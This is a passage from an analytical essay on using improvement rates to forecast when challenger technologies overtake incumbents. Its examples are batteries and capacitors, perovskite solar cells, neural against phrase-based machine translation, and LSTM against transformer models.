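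This would probably have been visible in 2005, though less clearly. Ziegler and Trancik cite an earlier estimate that lithium-ion prices fell by 9.9% a year between 1998 and 2005, but by only 5.4% a year over the last three years of that period. Both rates are higher than 3.1%, but someone who looked only at the last three years might have concluded that lithium-ion had little room left to improve, just before a long period of rapid improvement.

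The formula that predicts improvement rates from patents does better on these four technologies than the measured rates do. Triulzi and Magee list predictions of 0.161 for solar, 0.066 for wind, 0.121 for batteries and 0.088 for capacitors. The formula ranks batteries above capacitors, the reverse of the measured order, and this fits the later fall in battery costs. However, the patents run to 2015, so the formula had some benefit of hindsight.

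### From 8.8% to 29% a year

Lithium-ion's rate of improvement is uncertain even when it is separated from other batteries. The price series used in earlier studies imply yearly falls of between 8.8% and 29%. The price halves every seven and a half years at the lower rate and every two years at the higher one.

Some of the disagreement again comes from which cells each series includes. Cylindrical cells cost less than flat ones, so a series for cylindrical cells differs from one for all shapes. The series with the 29% fall is short and covers only cells for cars. Other studies differ in the years they cover or in whether they adjust for inflation.

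These differences lead to very different forecasts. In the preprint of the same study, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) extended each series along its own trend. Depending on the series, the cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour between 2009 and 2027, and $20 between 2015 and 2042.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the metric. Lithium-ion cells became more compact as they became cheaper, with the best storing about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and over 700 in 2018. Price per kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect this gain, although a phone maker would pay for it. Ziegler and Trancik therefore divided the price per kilowatt-hour by the energy stored per litre. This adjusted price fell by 17% a year, compared with 13% for the unadjusted price.

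Because the two measures are multiplied together, their improvement rates add up:

k = 0.140 + 0.047w

Here 0.140 is the rate for energy per dollar, 0.047 is the rate for energy per litre, and w is how much the buyer cares about compactness relative to price. Ziegler and Trancik set w to 1 because they had no survey of what buyers wanted. For a phone maker, w might be higher. For a grid operator with plenty of land, it is close to zero, so the 13% figure applies.

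Ziegler and Trancik suggested that the price of grid batteries might fall faster because their makers need not work on size and weight. This seems to have happened. About 94% of new grid batteries in 2025 used lithium iron phosphate, a lithium-ion chemistry that is cheaper than the nickel-based ones it displaced but stores less energy per kilogram. In 2026 battery racks for stationary storage cost $89 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $104 for electric vehicle packs, even though rack prices had risen 23% in a year.

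### How long capacitors would stay heavier

In the 30-domain dataset, k for energy per kilogram is 0.070 for batteries, 0.090 for flywheels, which store energy in a spinning wheel, and 0.146 for capacitors. Again, capacitors improve fastest, but the rate is of little use without the starting level.

Koh and Magee's data supply that level. Around 2005 the best battery stored 190 watt-hours per kilogram and the best flywheel 117. Capacitors stored about a hundredth as much as the best batteries, or roughly 2 watt-hours per kilogram. The time they would need to catch up is

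t = ln(100) ÷ (0.146 − 0.070) = 61 years

which puts the crossing in about 2066. If the starting gap was really 50-fold, the wait is 51 years, and if it was 200-fold, 70 years. Errors in the two slopes widen the range to between about 45 and 90 years, even assuming that the errors are independent. And if batteries had stopped improving altogether in 2005, capacitors would still have needed until 2037 to match them.

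Other measurements of capacitors and batteries give shorter times for capacitors to catch up. Koh and Magee found that capacitors trailed batteries by a factor of about 100, both per litre and per kilogram.

| Metric and source | k, batteries | k, capacitors | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, Triulzi and Magee | 0.070 | 0.146 | 61 |
| Energy per kilogram, Koh and Magee | 0.028 | 0.148 | 38 |
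| Energy per litre, Koh and Magee | 0.037 | 0.215 | 26 |

Koh and Magee's capacitor rate per kilogram is almost identical to the dataset's. Their battery rates differ because Koh and Magee's series begins in 1884 and the dataset's begins in 1970, and as a result the wait differs by 23 years.

The 61-year forecast is also physically implausible. By 2066 a battery improving at 0.070 a year would store about 13,000 watt-hours per kilogram, slightly more than petrol does, and no known battery chemistry could come close to that in practice. Battery improvement would have to slow long before the crossing, and capacitors would still need decades of improvement to reach the level where batteries levelled off. At 0.146 a year, capacitors should already store about 40 watt-hours per kilogram, but ordinary supercapacitors on sale store roughly 5 to 10.

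Flywheels had a much smaller gap to close. At the dataset's rates, they would have caught up with batteries in 24 years, around 2029. But the difference between the two rates, 0.090 and 0.070, is within the margin of error, so the data are also consistent with flywheels never catching up. At Koh and Magee's rates, 11.1% for flywheels and 2.8% for batteries, they would have caught up in about 2011. Flywheels are nonetheless still used mostly for short-term storage.

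Energy per kilogram may be the wrong basis for comparing these devices. Capacitors and flywheels can release their energy very quickly and survive far more charging cycles than most batteries. They already outperform batteries where those qualities matter, so they can sell without matching a battery's capacity. Energy storage has at least two functions, supplying a burst of power and supplying energy for hours, and a single metric does not distinguish them.

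### Where to draw the boundary

Putting all batteries in one domain made lithium-ion look too slow on cost but too fast on energy per kilogram. The best lithium-ion cells went from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in 1991 to just over 250 in 2018, a k of 0.042, well below the dataset's 0.070 for all batteries. The broader series includes gains from switching to new chemistries as well as gains within each one, so anyone who projects it forward assumes that better chemistries will keep arriving at the same pace. Starting from 190 watt-hours per kilogram in 2005, a k of 0.070 would give about 470 in 2018, nearly twice what the best cells achieved.

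Narrower domains have noisier rates and can reach a ceiling sooner, as phthalic anhydride from naphthalene did. A sensible compromise is to keep one series for the whole function and a separate one for each type that could replace the leader, including types that are still behind. Each series needs every metric that matters to some group of buyers. Lithium iron phosphate took over the grid market on cost, but a series based only on energy per kilogram would have missed it because it would never have set a record on that metric.

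Sodium-ion batteries are now a candidate for such a series. Dardour and colleagues say these batteries are gaining commercial ground as lithium becomes more expensive. Sodium-ion cells store less energy per kilogram than the best lithium-ion cells, so a record of only the highest energy per kilogram would not show their progress.

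## Perovskite solar cells and other technologies measured before they are sold

Some challengers exist only in laboratories, so they have no price, customers or production figures. But researchers publish how well their prototypes perform, and one can estimate an improvement rate from those results.

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies, including organic transistors, quantum-dot displays and components for quantum computers, that had improved substantially before anyone made them commercially. Many improved by tens of percent a year. Funk and Magee traced the gains to research in which scientists created new materials (such as organic semiconductors that carry charge more easily), changed the processes for making devices, and made features smaller.

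These findings are hard to explain with theories that tie improvement to cumulative production, such as Wright's law, because a technology that nobody produces has no cumulative production. If research alone can bring large gains, a government can help a young technology improve without first subsidising sales.

The findings limit Wright's law more than they refute it. The law describes cost, while laboratories mostly measure performance, and nobody knows what a prototype would cost to make by the million. Laboratories also buy equipment and materials that other industries' production has already made cheap. Because Funk and Magee picked technologies that had improved quickly, their study can't show how common such improvement is or how often it leads to a product, and organic transistors, for example, are still rare in products.

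### Record efficiency since 2009

Perovskites are a family of crystals, and those in solar cells usually combine lead and iodine with a small organic molecule. Researchers can dissolve the ingredients and coat the solution onto glass, which could be much cheaper than growing and slicing silicon crystals.

In 2009, Tsutomu Miyasaka's group at Toin University of Yokohama made the first perovskite cells, which turned 3.8% of the light that reached them into electricity. The record efficiency reached 17.9% within five years and passed 25% by 2019, according to the website Live in the Future. It was 26.0% in June 2023 and 28.0% in June 2026, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2023, 2026).

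The table compares these records with silicon's. A cell made from a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about 33.7% of ordinary sunlight into electricity, because it can't absorb the least energetic light and loses some of the energy from the rest as heat. The shortfall is how far the perovskite record falls below that limit.

| Date | Silicon record | Perovskite record | Perovskite k since previous row | Shortfall (points) | Yearly rate at which the shortfall shrank |
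|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 25.0% | 3.8% | – | 29.9 | – |
| 2014 | 25.6% | 17.9% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 0.13 |
| 2019 | 26.7% | 25% | 0.07 | 8.7 | 0.12 |
| June 2023 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 0.01 | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| June 2026 | 28.1% | 28.0% | 0.02 | 5.7 | 0.10 |

In the first five years, perovskites improved at 0.31 a year and silicon at 0.005. With only five yearly changes, the relation between noise and rate of improvement that Farmer and Lafond found in cost data would give a standard error of about 0.11. The difference was therefore too large to attribute to chance, and it was visible in 2014, when perovskites were still far less efficient than silicon.

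Extrapolating that rate would have produced badly wrong forecasts. The crossing formula predicts that perovskites would overtake silicon a little over a year after 2014, but they have only just matched it. The same exponential passes the 33.7% limit in 2016 and reaches 100% by 2020. Efficiency can't keep growing by a constant percentage, so k had to fall.

The shortfall is a better guide because it accounts for the limit. It shrank at 0.13 a year up to 2014. Extending that decline would have given an efficiency of 25.4% in 2019, which is almost exactly right, and 30.3% in 2026, which is about two points too high. Physicists knew the limit long before 2014, so a forecaster could have used it then. This method would have missed the stall in progress between 2019 and 2023. The limit is slightly lower for the perovskites in most record cells, because they absorb a little less of the spectrum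 than the ideal material.

The recovery since 2023 may have taken more effort. Almora, Alvarez and colleagues found in *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* that the number of papers reporting perovskite devices had risen markedly in three years, although better literature searches may explain some of the increase. If the number of research groups grew as fast as the number of papers, the improvement per unit of effort was lower than the yearly rate suggests.

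Silicon also improved faster after 2023, at about 0.016 a year. In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi raised the silicon record again, to 28.29% (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). Silicon's 0.3-point lead over perovskites is within the measurement error. Silicon's limit is about 29.4%, so it has only 1.1 points left to gain, while perovskites may have four or five.

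A short burst of progress can look like the start of a rapid rise. The record efficiency of kesterite, a solar material made from copper, zinc and tin, rose from 13.0% to 14.9% in the six months before June 2023. That is a k of 0.27, close to the early perovskite rate, but the kesterite record had hardly moved for most of the previous decade. Perovskites had been improving for five years by 2014, which made their rate much more convincing.

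### Stacking perovskite on silicon

A perovskite layer can also sit on top of a silicon cell. In these *tandem* cells, the perovskite absorbs the more energetic light and the silicon absorbs much of what passes through. Their theoretical efficiency limit is about 45%, well above that of either material alone.

At the end of 2020, the British company Oxford PV held the efficiency record for tandem cells, at 29.52% (PV Tech, *Oxford PV pushes tandem SHJ/perovskite cell conversion efficiency to record 29.52%*). LONGi reached 33.9% in November 2023, 34.6% in June 2024 and 35.5% in July 2026 (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). The improvement rate was therefore 0.047 until November 2023 and 0.017 afterwards.

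These records come from cells of about one square centimetre, and larger cells have improved much faster. In 2023 Oxford PV reached 28.6% on a commercial-size cell of 258 square centimetres, according to PV Tech's *Oxford PV posts 28.6% efficiency on commercial perovskite-silicon tandem cell*. By June 2026 LONGi had reached 34.3% at about the same size, which implies a k of 0.06. The gap between large and small cells has shrunk from about five percentage points to about one. Progress in the headline record slowed just as researchers were solving one of the main problems in making tandems commercially, so that record alone would have been misleading.

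Tandems also complicate the competition between perovskites and silicon. If tandems succeed, perovskites will enter the market as an addition to silicon and will benefit from improvements in it.

### Area

The US National Laboratory of the Rockies maintains the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*, which includes only results that an independent laboratory has confirmed at 25°C under a standard spectrum. The chart's rules specify how to measure a cell's area but not how long the cell must keep working, so a tiny cell that soon stops working can set a world record.

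The 28.0% perovskite cell measured 0.05 square centimetres, the smallest size that the research group behind the efficiency tables accepts. Efficiency falls as cells get bigger, partly because a thin film is hard to deposit evenly over a large area and partly because current has to travel further through the transparent layer that collects it.

| Device | Area | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Perovskite cell | 0.05 cm² | 28.0% |
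| Perovskite panel | 900 cm² | 23.5% |
| Perovskite panel | 0.72 m² | 19.3% |
| Perovskite panel | 2.81 m² | 19.6% |
| Tandem cell | 1 cm² | 35.2% |
| Tandem cell | 261 cm² | 34.3% |
| Tandem panel | 1.7 m² | 29.4% |
| Silicon cell | 140 cm² | 28.1% |
| Silicon panel | 1.9 m² | 26.4% |

The largest perovskite panel is 30% less efficient than the record perovskite cell, while the corresponding loss for silicon is 6%. Small perovskite cells are almost as efficient as silicon, but a full-size perovskite panel is about as far behind silicon as the small cells were around 2015.

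Some of the differences in the table are due to different companies and recipes. A study at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gives a fairer comparison because it used one technique at two sizes. The researchers added nanoparticles of the pigment Prussian blue to stabilise the perovskite film. Climate Solutions News' *Prussian Blue Lifts Perovskite Solar Cell Efficiency to 26.9 Per Cent* (2026) reports an efficiency of 26.9% for a cell and 22.9% for a panel of 756 square centimetres, a relative loss of 15%.

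Large perovskite panels are now improving in bigger steps than small cells. In November 2026, the Chinese company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales announced a 2.81-square-metre panel with an efficiency of 19.6%. This beat the previous best for comparable panels by 2.56 percentage points, a relative gain of 15%, according to Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026). The small-cell record took more than seven years to rise by 12%. One step is not enough to calculate a rate, but full-size panels clearly need their own data series.

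### Lifetime

Light, heat and moisture damage perovskites. The earliest cells contained a liquid that dissolved the perovskite, and they lasted only minutes. Around 2012 several groups replaced the liquid with a solid layer, which improved lifetime and efficiency.

By the early 2020s, a tandem cell made from two perovskite layers kept 80% of its peak efficiency after 1,500 hours of continuous operation, according to PV Tech's *NREL perovskite experiment reveals improved stability, researchers claim 30%+ efficiency is possible*. Going from about ten minutes to 1,500 hours is a 9,000-fold increase, or thirteen doublings in roughly thirteen years. That gives a k of about 0.7, more than twice the best five-year rate for efficiency. This figure is very rough because the tests used different cells, conditions and definitions of failure.

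Even so, the cell lost a fifth of its efficiency in 1,500 hours, which is roughly one year's worth of light. At the 16% average capacity factor of new solar plants, a panel produces the equivalent of about 1,400 hours at full power each year. Manufacturers of silicon panels typically guarantee at least 80% of the original output after 25 years, or about 35,000 hours at full power. By this measure, lifetime has to rise another 23-fold, a far larger gap than the one remaining in efficiency.

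Newer record cells don't necessarily last longer. In 2026 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences set a record of 28.04% for a tandem of perovskite and organic material. It kept 90% of its efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light, according to Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026). At the same percentage rate of loss, it would fall to 80% after about 1,300 hours, slightly sooner than the older cell. The two cells have different designs, so this comparison doesn't establish a trend.

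The 2026 cell illustrates how researchers make perovskites more durable. Its top layer needs both iodine and bromine to absorb the right part of the spectrum, but under light the two tend to separate, which lowers the voltage. The researchers added a molecule that slows the clumping of bromine while the film forms. Light then converts this molecule into another, which holds the ions in place. Funk and Magee would count this as a new material. Making features smaller, which greatly improved computer chips, does little for a technology that has to cover large areas.

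Nobody can calculate a reliable improvement rate for cell lifetime because laboratories have not agreed on how to test it. Almora and colleagues note that several institutions certify efficiency, but standard methods for evaluating and certifying other qualities are still in development. Their 2025 survey was the first in its annual series to include the time a cell takes to lose 5% of its output. They describe recent progress on durability as inconsistent, especially in tandem cells.

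One standard test for finished panels keeps them at 85°C and 85% relative humidity for 1,000 hours. Oxford PV says its cells and modules have passed industry reliability tests. Passing rules out some early failures but doesn't establish that a panel will last 25 years. Perovskite panels have a short outdoor record because the technology is young, and faster research can't reduce the time needed to observe 25 years of outdoor use.

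### Cost over a panel's life

Buyers of solar power care most about cost per unit of electricity over the life of the panel. Efficiency and lifetime both raise the amount of electricity that a given area produces, so to a first approximation

k for lifetime energy per dollar = k for efficiency + k for lifetime + k for panel area per dollar

The last term is missing for perovskites because too few panels are on sale for a price history. A made-up example shows how much it would matter. Suppose a silicon plant lasts 30 years and costs 100, with 30 for panels and 70 for everything else. Its panels are 26.4% efficient. Perovskite panels covering the same area are 19.6% efficient and cost half as much, so the whole plant costs 85.

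The perovskite plant produces 74% as much electricity, which makes each unit of electricity about 15% more expensive even if the panels last equally long. If the perovskite panels last ten years and the owner has to buy three sets, each unit costs 55% more. These figures leave out interest and the labour of replacing panels.

Tandem panels look more promising. At 29.4% efficiency, they would produce 11% more electricity than the silicon plant, so they could cost 41 instead of 30 and still match silicon's cost per unit of electricity. But if they lasted only 15 years, the owner would need two sets, and each could cost no more than 21. That is less than the silicon panels cost, although a tandem contains a silicon cell as well as a perovskite one. Extending a tandem's lifetime from 15 to 30 years would therefore be worth far more than another point of efficiency.

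### Production in 2026

Seventeen years after the first cells, perovskites have barely entered the market. Live in the Future puts the output of Oxford PV's factory at roughly 100 megawatts a year, about 0.02% of the 511 gigawatts of solar capacity added worldwide in 2025. Chinese companies, including UtmoLight, have built larger production lines, but reliable sales figures are hard to find. Even sales of five gigawatts a year would be only about 1% of the market. PV Tech's *SERIS claims record 26.4% efficiency with perovskite-organic tandem solar cell* calls poor stability a key barrier to widespread commercial use.

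The early improvement rate was a good reason to fund research. In 2014 perovskite cells were less efficient than silicon, didn't last and had no sales, so a comparison of levels would have ruled them out. Small perovskite cells have since matched silicon's efficiency, and tandem cells that combine the two materials have exceeded the limit for silicon alone. But the rate covered only efficiency, so it was not enough to justify building a factory. An investor also needed to know how quickly lifetime was improving, and the data to estimate that still don't exist.

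## Neural against phrase-based machine translation, 2013 to 2017

Machine translation researchers test rival systems every year on shared texts, so they have a regular record of results, which research on perovskite lifetimes lacks. In 2013 phrase-based translation still dominated the field, as it had since the 2000s. By 2017 neural networks had replaced it in the leading systems.

### Phrase pairs and neural networks

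A phrase-based system starts from millions of sentences and their human translations. Software works out which words correspond and stores short phrase pairs, such as "the red house" and "das rote Haus", along with how often each occurs. To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks up candidate translations, tries them in different orders and keeps the combination with the highest score:

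score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₘhₘ

Each h measures one property of the candidate, such as how often translators used a phrase pair or how probable the output is as a German sentence. Each λ is a weight that developers tune on sample translations. *Edinburgh's Statistical Machine Translation Systems for WMT16* (Williams, Sennrich and colleagues, 2016) describes systems with 500 to 1,000 such measures and phrases of up to five words. Related syntax-based systems also build a grammatical tree for the output. This helps with German, where a verb may belong many words away from its place in English.

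A neural system translates with a single network instead of stored phrases. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the translation one word at a time, giving more weight at each step to the source words that matter most for the next word. The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the source sentence and the translated words before it. Training adjusts the entire network at once to make the human translations more probable, so nobody has to design or tune separate parts.

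BLEU, the usual automatic score, measures how much of the output also appears in a human translation:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that match, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human translation, in which case it is exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the human translation and the output. If 60% of single words match, 35% of pairs, 20% of triples and 12% of four-word sequences, the score is 26.6. Output with the same match rates but 10% shorter than the human translation would score 23.8. A good translation that uses different words scores badly, so even professional translators score far below 100.

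### Edinburgh's yearly scores

The University of Edinburgh entered systems of all three kinds in the shared task at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016) charts how each year's English-to-German systems scored on the same test, the news articles from 2013. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2018) adds a neural score for 2017.

| System | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
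|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

Three of these numbers match those in the papers that describe the systems. Williams and colleagues report the phrase-based scores for 2015 and 2016. *Edinburgh's Syntax-Based Systems at WMT 2015* (Williams, Sennrich and colleagues, 2015) reports the syntax score of 22.0 and gives 19.8 for a baseline roughly equal to the 2014 syntax system, a little below the chart's 20.2. The neural scores appear only in Sennrich's charts, and the first is the University of Montréal's, because Edinburgh had no neural entry in 2015.

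On these scores, neural translation was in last place in 2015, 1.9 points behind phrase-based translation and 3.1 behind syntax-based. Comparing rates of improvement would not have helped, because neural translation had only one score and so no measurable rate. The comparison would have favoured syntax-based translation, which had gained 1.3 points a year since 2013, while phrase-based translation had gained 0.25. At that pace the syntax-based system would have reached 23.3 in 2016, but it reached 22.1.

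The source of the syntax system's gain was more informative than its size. The 2015 paper breaks the 2.2-point improvement into steps, and 1.4 points came from two neural language models, which rate how natural the German output is. Neural networks were already the best available tool for this part of translation, though systems that used them for the whole task still scored lowest.

By 2016 the neural series had two data points, which gave a slope of 5.8 points a year (k = 0.27), compared with 0.7 for phrase-based translation and 0.1 for syntax-based. But neural translation was already 2.6 points ahead of its nearest rival by then, so the rate identified the winner no earlier than the level did.

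The neural score's 5.8-point gain in 2016 was also a poor guide to the following year. A second gain of that size would have taken the score to 30.5 in 2017, but it rose by only 1.3 points, to 26.0. The two gains average 3.6 points a year, with a standard error of about 2.3.

Much of the 2016 jump came from training neural systems on ordinary German text as well as translations, a gain each team could make only once. Phrase-based systems had always learned from both, but early neural systems could not. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) got around this with back-translation: they machine-translated German news into English and trained on the resulting pairs. On the 2015 test, their system scored 22.4 without back-translation, below Edinburgh's phrase-based (23.7) and syntax-based (24.5) systems of the same year. Back-translation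 raised the score to 25.8, and combining several versions of the network raised it to 28.1.

Edinburgh also used the 2013 test as one of its validation sets, which help developers decide when to stop training. This may have raised the 24.7 score slightly, but it cannot explain the lead, because the neural system beat the syntax system by 3.6 points on the new 2016 test, a wider margin than on the 2013 test.

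### What level meant in 2015

Human judges rated neural translation higher in 2015 than BLEU suggests. In *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016) note that volunteers at WMT 2015 ranked Montréal's system first for English to German. According to Williams and colleagues, Edinburgh's syntax system shared first place. A few months later, in a TED talk translation competition, a neural system beat every phrase-based rival by at least 5.3 BLEU points. Dismissing neural translation because of its BLEU score of 18.9 therefore meant relying on one test and one metric.

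BLEU can also mislead in the other direction. For English to Russian in 2016, judges gave first place to PROMT, which was built on hand-written rules and had a BLEU score of 22.3. They placed Edinburgh's neural system, which scored 26.0, somewhere between second and fifth.

Changing the test from year to year would have made any estimate of the rate of improvement unreliable. Edinburgh's 2015 phrase-based system scored 22.8 on the 2015 test and 28.3 on the 2016 test. Its successor scored 28.4 on the 2016 test. Comparing each system's score on its own year's test would show a gain of 5.6 points, almost all of it due to the new articles in the 2016 test.

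### Word order and other sub-tasks

A single score for whole sentences cannot show which parts of translation a method does well. Bentivogli and colleagues studied English-to-German output from the TED competition. Five professional translators had corrected 600 sentences from each system, making as few edits as possible. The table compares the neural system with a standard phrase-based one, and its figures for position come from Sennrich's summary of the study.

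| Edits per 100 words | Phrase-based | Neural | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 29.0 | 21.1 | 27% |
| Wrong, missing or extra word | 23.2 | 18.7 | 19% |
| Right word, wrong grammatical form | 5.1 | 3.0 | 41% |
| Right word, wrong position | 3.5 | 1.5 | 57% |

The categories come from slightly different counts, so they do not add up to the total. Bentivogli and colleagues measure grammatical form relative to each system's other errors, which gives the neural system a smaller advantage of at least 19% over the best rival. By either measure, the largest gain was in word order. Phrase-based systems struggle with word order because they move short blocks around, while a neural decoder has access to the entire sentence when it chooses each word.

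The quality of neural translation fell by 15.4% on sentences of more than 35 words compared with the next shorter group. This was about twice the average fall for phrase-based systems, though neural systems still translated these sentences better. Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2018), in *Neural versus phrase-based MT quality*, added English-to-French translation and found that the handling of proper nouns still needed improvement.

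Human ratings from 2016 show a similar split. In translation from four languages into English, Edinburgh's neural system beat an anonymous online service by an average of 13% on fluency but only 1% on preserving meaning. Someone who cared mainly about accuracy would have had less reason to switch.

All these figures compare levels at one date. To use word order as an early signal, someone would have had to count the same errors in 2013 and 2014 too.

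Sennrich reports that Edinburgh's single German-to-English networks improved from 83.5% in 2016 to 86.7% in 2017 on one sub-task, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word such as the German *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a queue. For each of 7,359 examples, the testers gave the network a correct English translation and copies with the wrong sense. The score is the share of examples in which the network assigned the correct translation the highest probability. Humans score about 96%.

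The improvement rate depends on what one counts:

- correct answers: ln(86.7 ÷ 83.5) = 0.04 a year
- errors: ln(16.5 ÷ 13.3) = 0.22 a year
- errors beyond the human level: ln(12.5 ÷ 9.3) = 0.30 a year

Progress looks negligible by the first figure, while the last implies that the gap to humans halves every 2.3 years. With so many examples, chance differences in which test sentences were chosen change the error rate's k by only about 0.08 in either direction. One yearly change is still not enough to show whether the pace is typical.

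As an invented example of using several sub-task rates together, suppose the incumbent stays at 29 errors per 100 words while a challenger improves.

| Errors per 100 words | Incumbent | Challenger, year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Yearly rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Word form | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| Word choice | 20 | 40 | 34 | 29 | 0.16 |
| Total | 29 | 54 | 43 | 35 | 0.22 |

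The challenger's total is worse throughout, but it leads on word order from year one, which is a reason to take it seriously. The rate of improvement in word order is a bad basis for predicting when the challenger will take the overall lead, because it would put that date before year two. Word choice makes up more than 80% of the remaining errors and improves slowest, so it largely determines when the challenger overtakes the incumbent. Projecting each row separately gives the challenger a total of 28.8 in year three, just below the incumbent's.

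### Scores against the amount of training text

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each kind of system improved with more training data, which can be done without waiting years. They trained neural and phrase-based systems on a collection of English–Spanish translations with 385.7 million English words, then on half of it, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1,024. They also gave phrase-based systems a large language model built from about two billion additional words of Spanish. The table shows every second step.

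| English words of training text | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 1.5 million | 11.9 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| 6 million | 18.2 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96 million | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

(For the phrase-based system with all the data, their chart gives 28.6 and their text 28.4.)

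When trained on the smallest sample, the neural system was useless, turning a sentence about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. But each doubling of the data added an average of 3.0 BLEU points to the neural score and 1.2 to the phrase-based score, and the neural system took the lead at roughly 15 million words.

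A test at 6 million words would have shown neural translation four points behind phrase-based translation, but not how more data would change the gap. Training both systems on smaller samples of the same 6 million words would have shown that neural translation was improving faster with data. Extending the two lines puts the crossing at between 17 and 27 million words, depending on how many of the smaller samples one uses, which is close to where it happened. Successive halves of a dataset add up to about the size of the full dataset, so if training time is proportional to data, training for the whole curve takes about twice as long as a single full run.

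Extended further, to 386 million words, the same lines give a neural score of at least 37, which is six points too high. Neural gains shrank as the data grew, and both kinds of system gained 0.8 points in the last doubling.

The result also depends on which phrase-based system is treated as the incumbent. Against the one with the large language model, the neural system took the lead somewhere between 96 and 193 million words, about ten times as much data as it needed to beat the plain version. At 50 million words, it was ahead of the plain version but behind the one with the large language model.

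More training text helps only if it resembles what users want to translate. Koehn and Knowles trained German-to-English systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. When systems trained on medical text translated legal documents, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. The neural errors were also harder for a reader who knows no German to notice. Given the German for "Look around you", a phrase-based system trained on medical text left words untranslated, while a neural system trained on the Koran produced a fluent but wrong sentence, "Take heed of your own souls."

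### Researchers, chips and borrowed techniques

The yearly scores only weakly support the idea that a challenger's rate of improvement identifies it early. Neural translation was already ahead by the time it had the two scores needed to calculate a rate, and those scores came from different universities. The slope of scores against training data is better evidence, because it can reveal a promising method while it still scores lower than its rival. But Koehn and Knowles published that slope only in 2017, after neural systems had overtaken phrase-based ones, so it shows what a careful investor could have measured but not that anyone measured it in time.

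The yearly rate also reflects causes other than improvements in the method, such as increased effort. More researchers took up neural translation as it began to succeed, and by 2016 companies such as Google and Systran were adopting it. Nobody has published figures for the effort behind each series, so correcting the rate for effort would require guesswork.

Faster chips made neural translation practical. Sennrich's timeline starts with a 1987 network that had a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words and then skips to 2013. Bentivogli and colleagues say that neural systems needed too much computation to compete until 2015. Even in 2016, one graphics chip could back-translate only about 200,000 sentences a day, so the 3.6 million that Edinburgh used for English to German would have taken one chip 18 days. But in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang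 (2016) compared neural and phrase-based systems in 30 translation directions and judged that neural systems could already run fast enough for commercial use.

Hardware explains less of the gain in 2017. In *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17*, Sennrich, Birch and colleagues (2017) report that single networks gained 1.5 to 3 BLEU points over 2016 across six translation directions. They credit most of this to deeper networks and to layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. They trained each network on a single graphics chip, so the gain did not depend on a large computing budget.

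The older systems also borrowed techniques from neural translation. The 2015 syntax system used neural language models, and Edinburgh's 2016 phrase-based system for Finnish adopted a neural team's method of splitting rare words into pieces, which raised its score from 22.2 to 23.4. Such borrowing makes an incumbent technology look as if it still has room to improve, when part of its progress comes from the challenger.

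By 2026 neural networks have almost entirely replaced phrase-based systems. Transformers have in turn replaced the recurrent networks of 2016, and general-purpose language models now do much of the work that once needed a dedicated translation system. Languages with little written text remain harder to translate well.

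## Two neural-network designs, LSTM and transformer, as computing power grows

Many of the recurrent networks that won in machine translation around 2016 were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a design from 1997. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced them. In this comparison, the LSTM is the incumbent and the transformer is the challenger. Researchers can still train both designs from scratch, at any size and on the same text, so they can measure how each improves with computing power without relying on old records.

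### A running memory and a direct comparison

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps what it has learned from the text in a list of numbers of fixed length. At each token it updates every number in the list:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The network computes f and i from the current token and its own previous output. Both lie between 0 and 1. They are called gates because f controls how much of the old memory stays and i controls how much new content enters. Another gate controls how much of the memory goes into the prediction. If f stays at 0.9 for some entry, 35% of the original content is left after ten tokens and 0.5% after fifty. The network can learn to hold f near 1 for something important, but everything it will need later has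 to fit into the same list.

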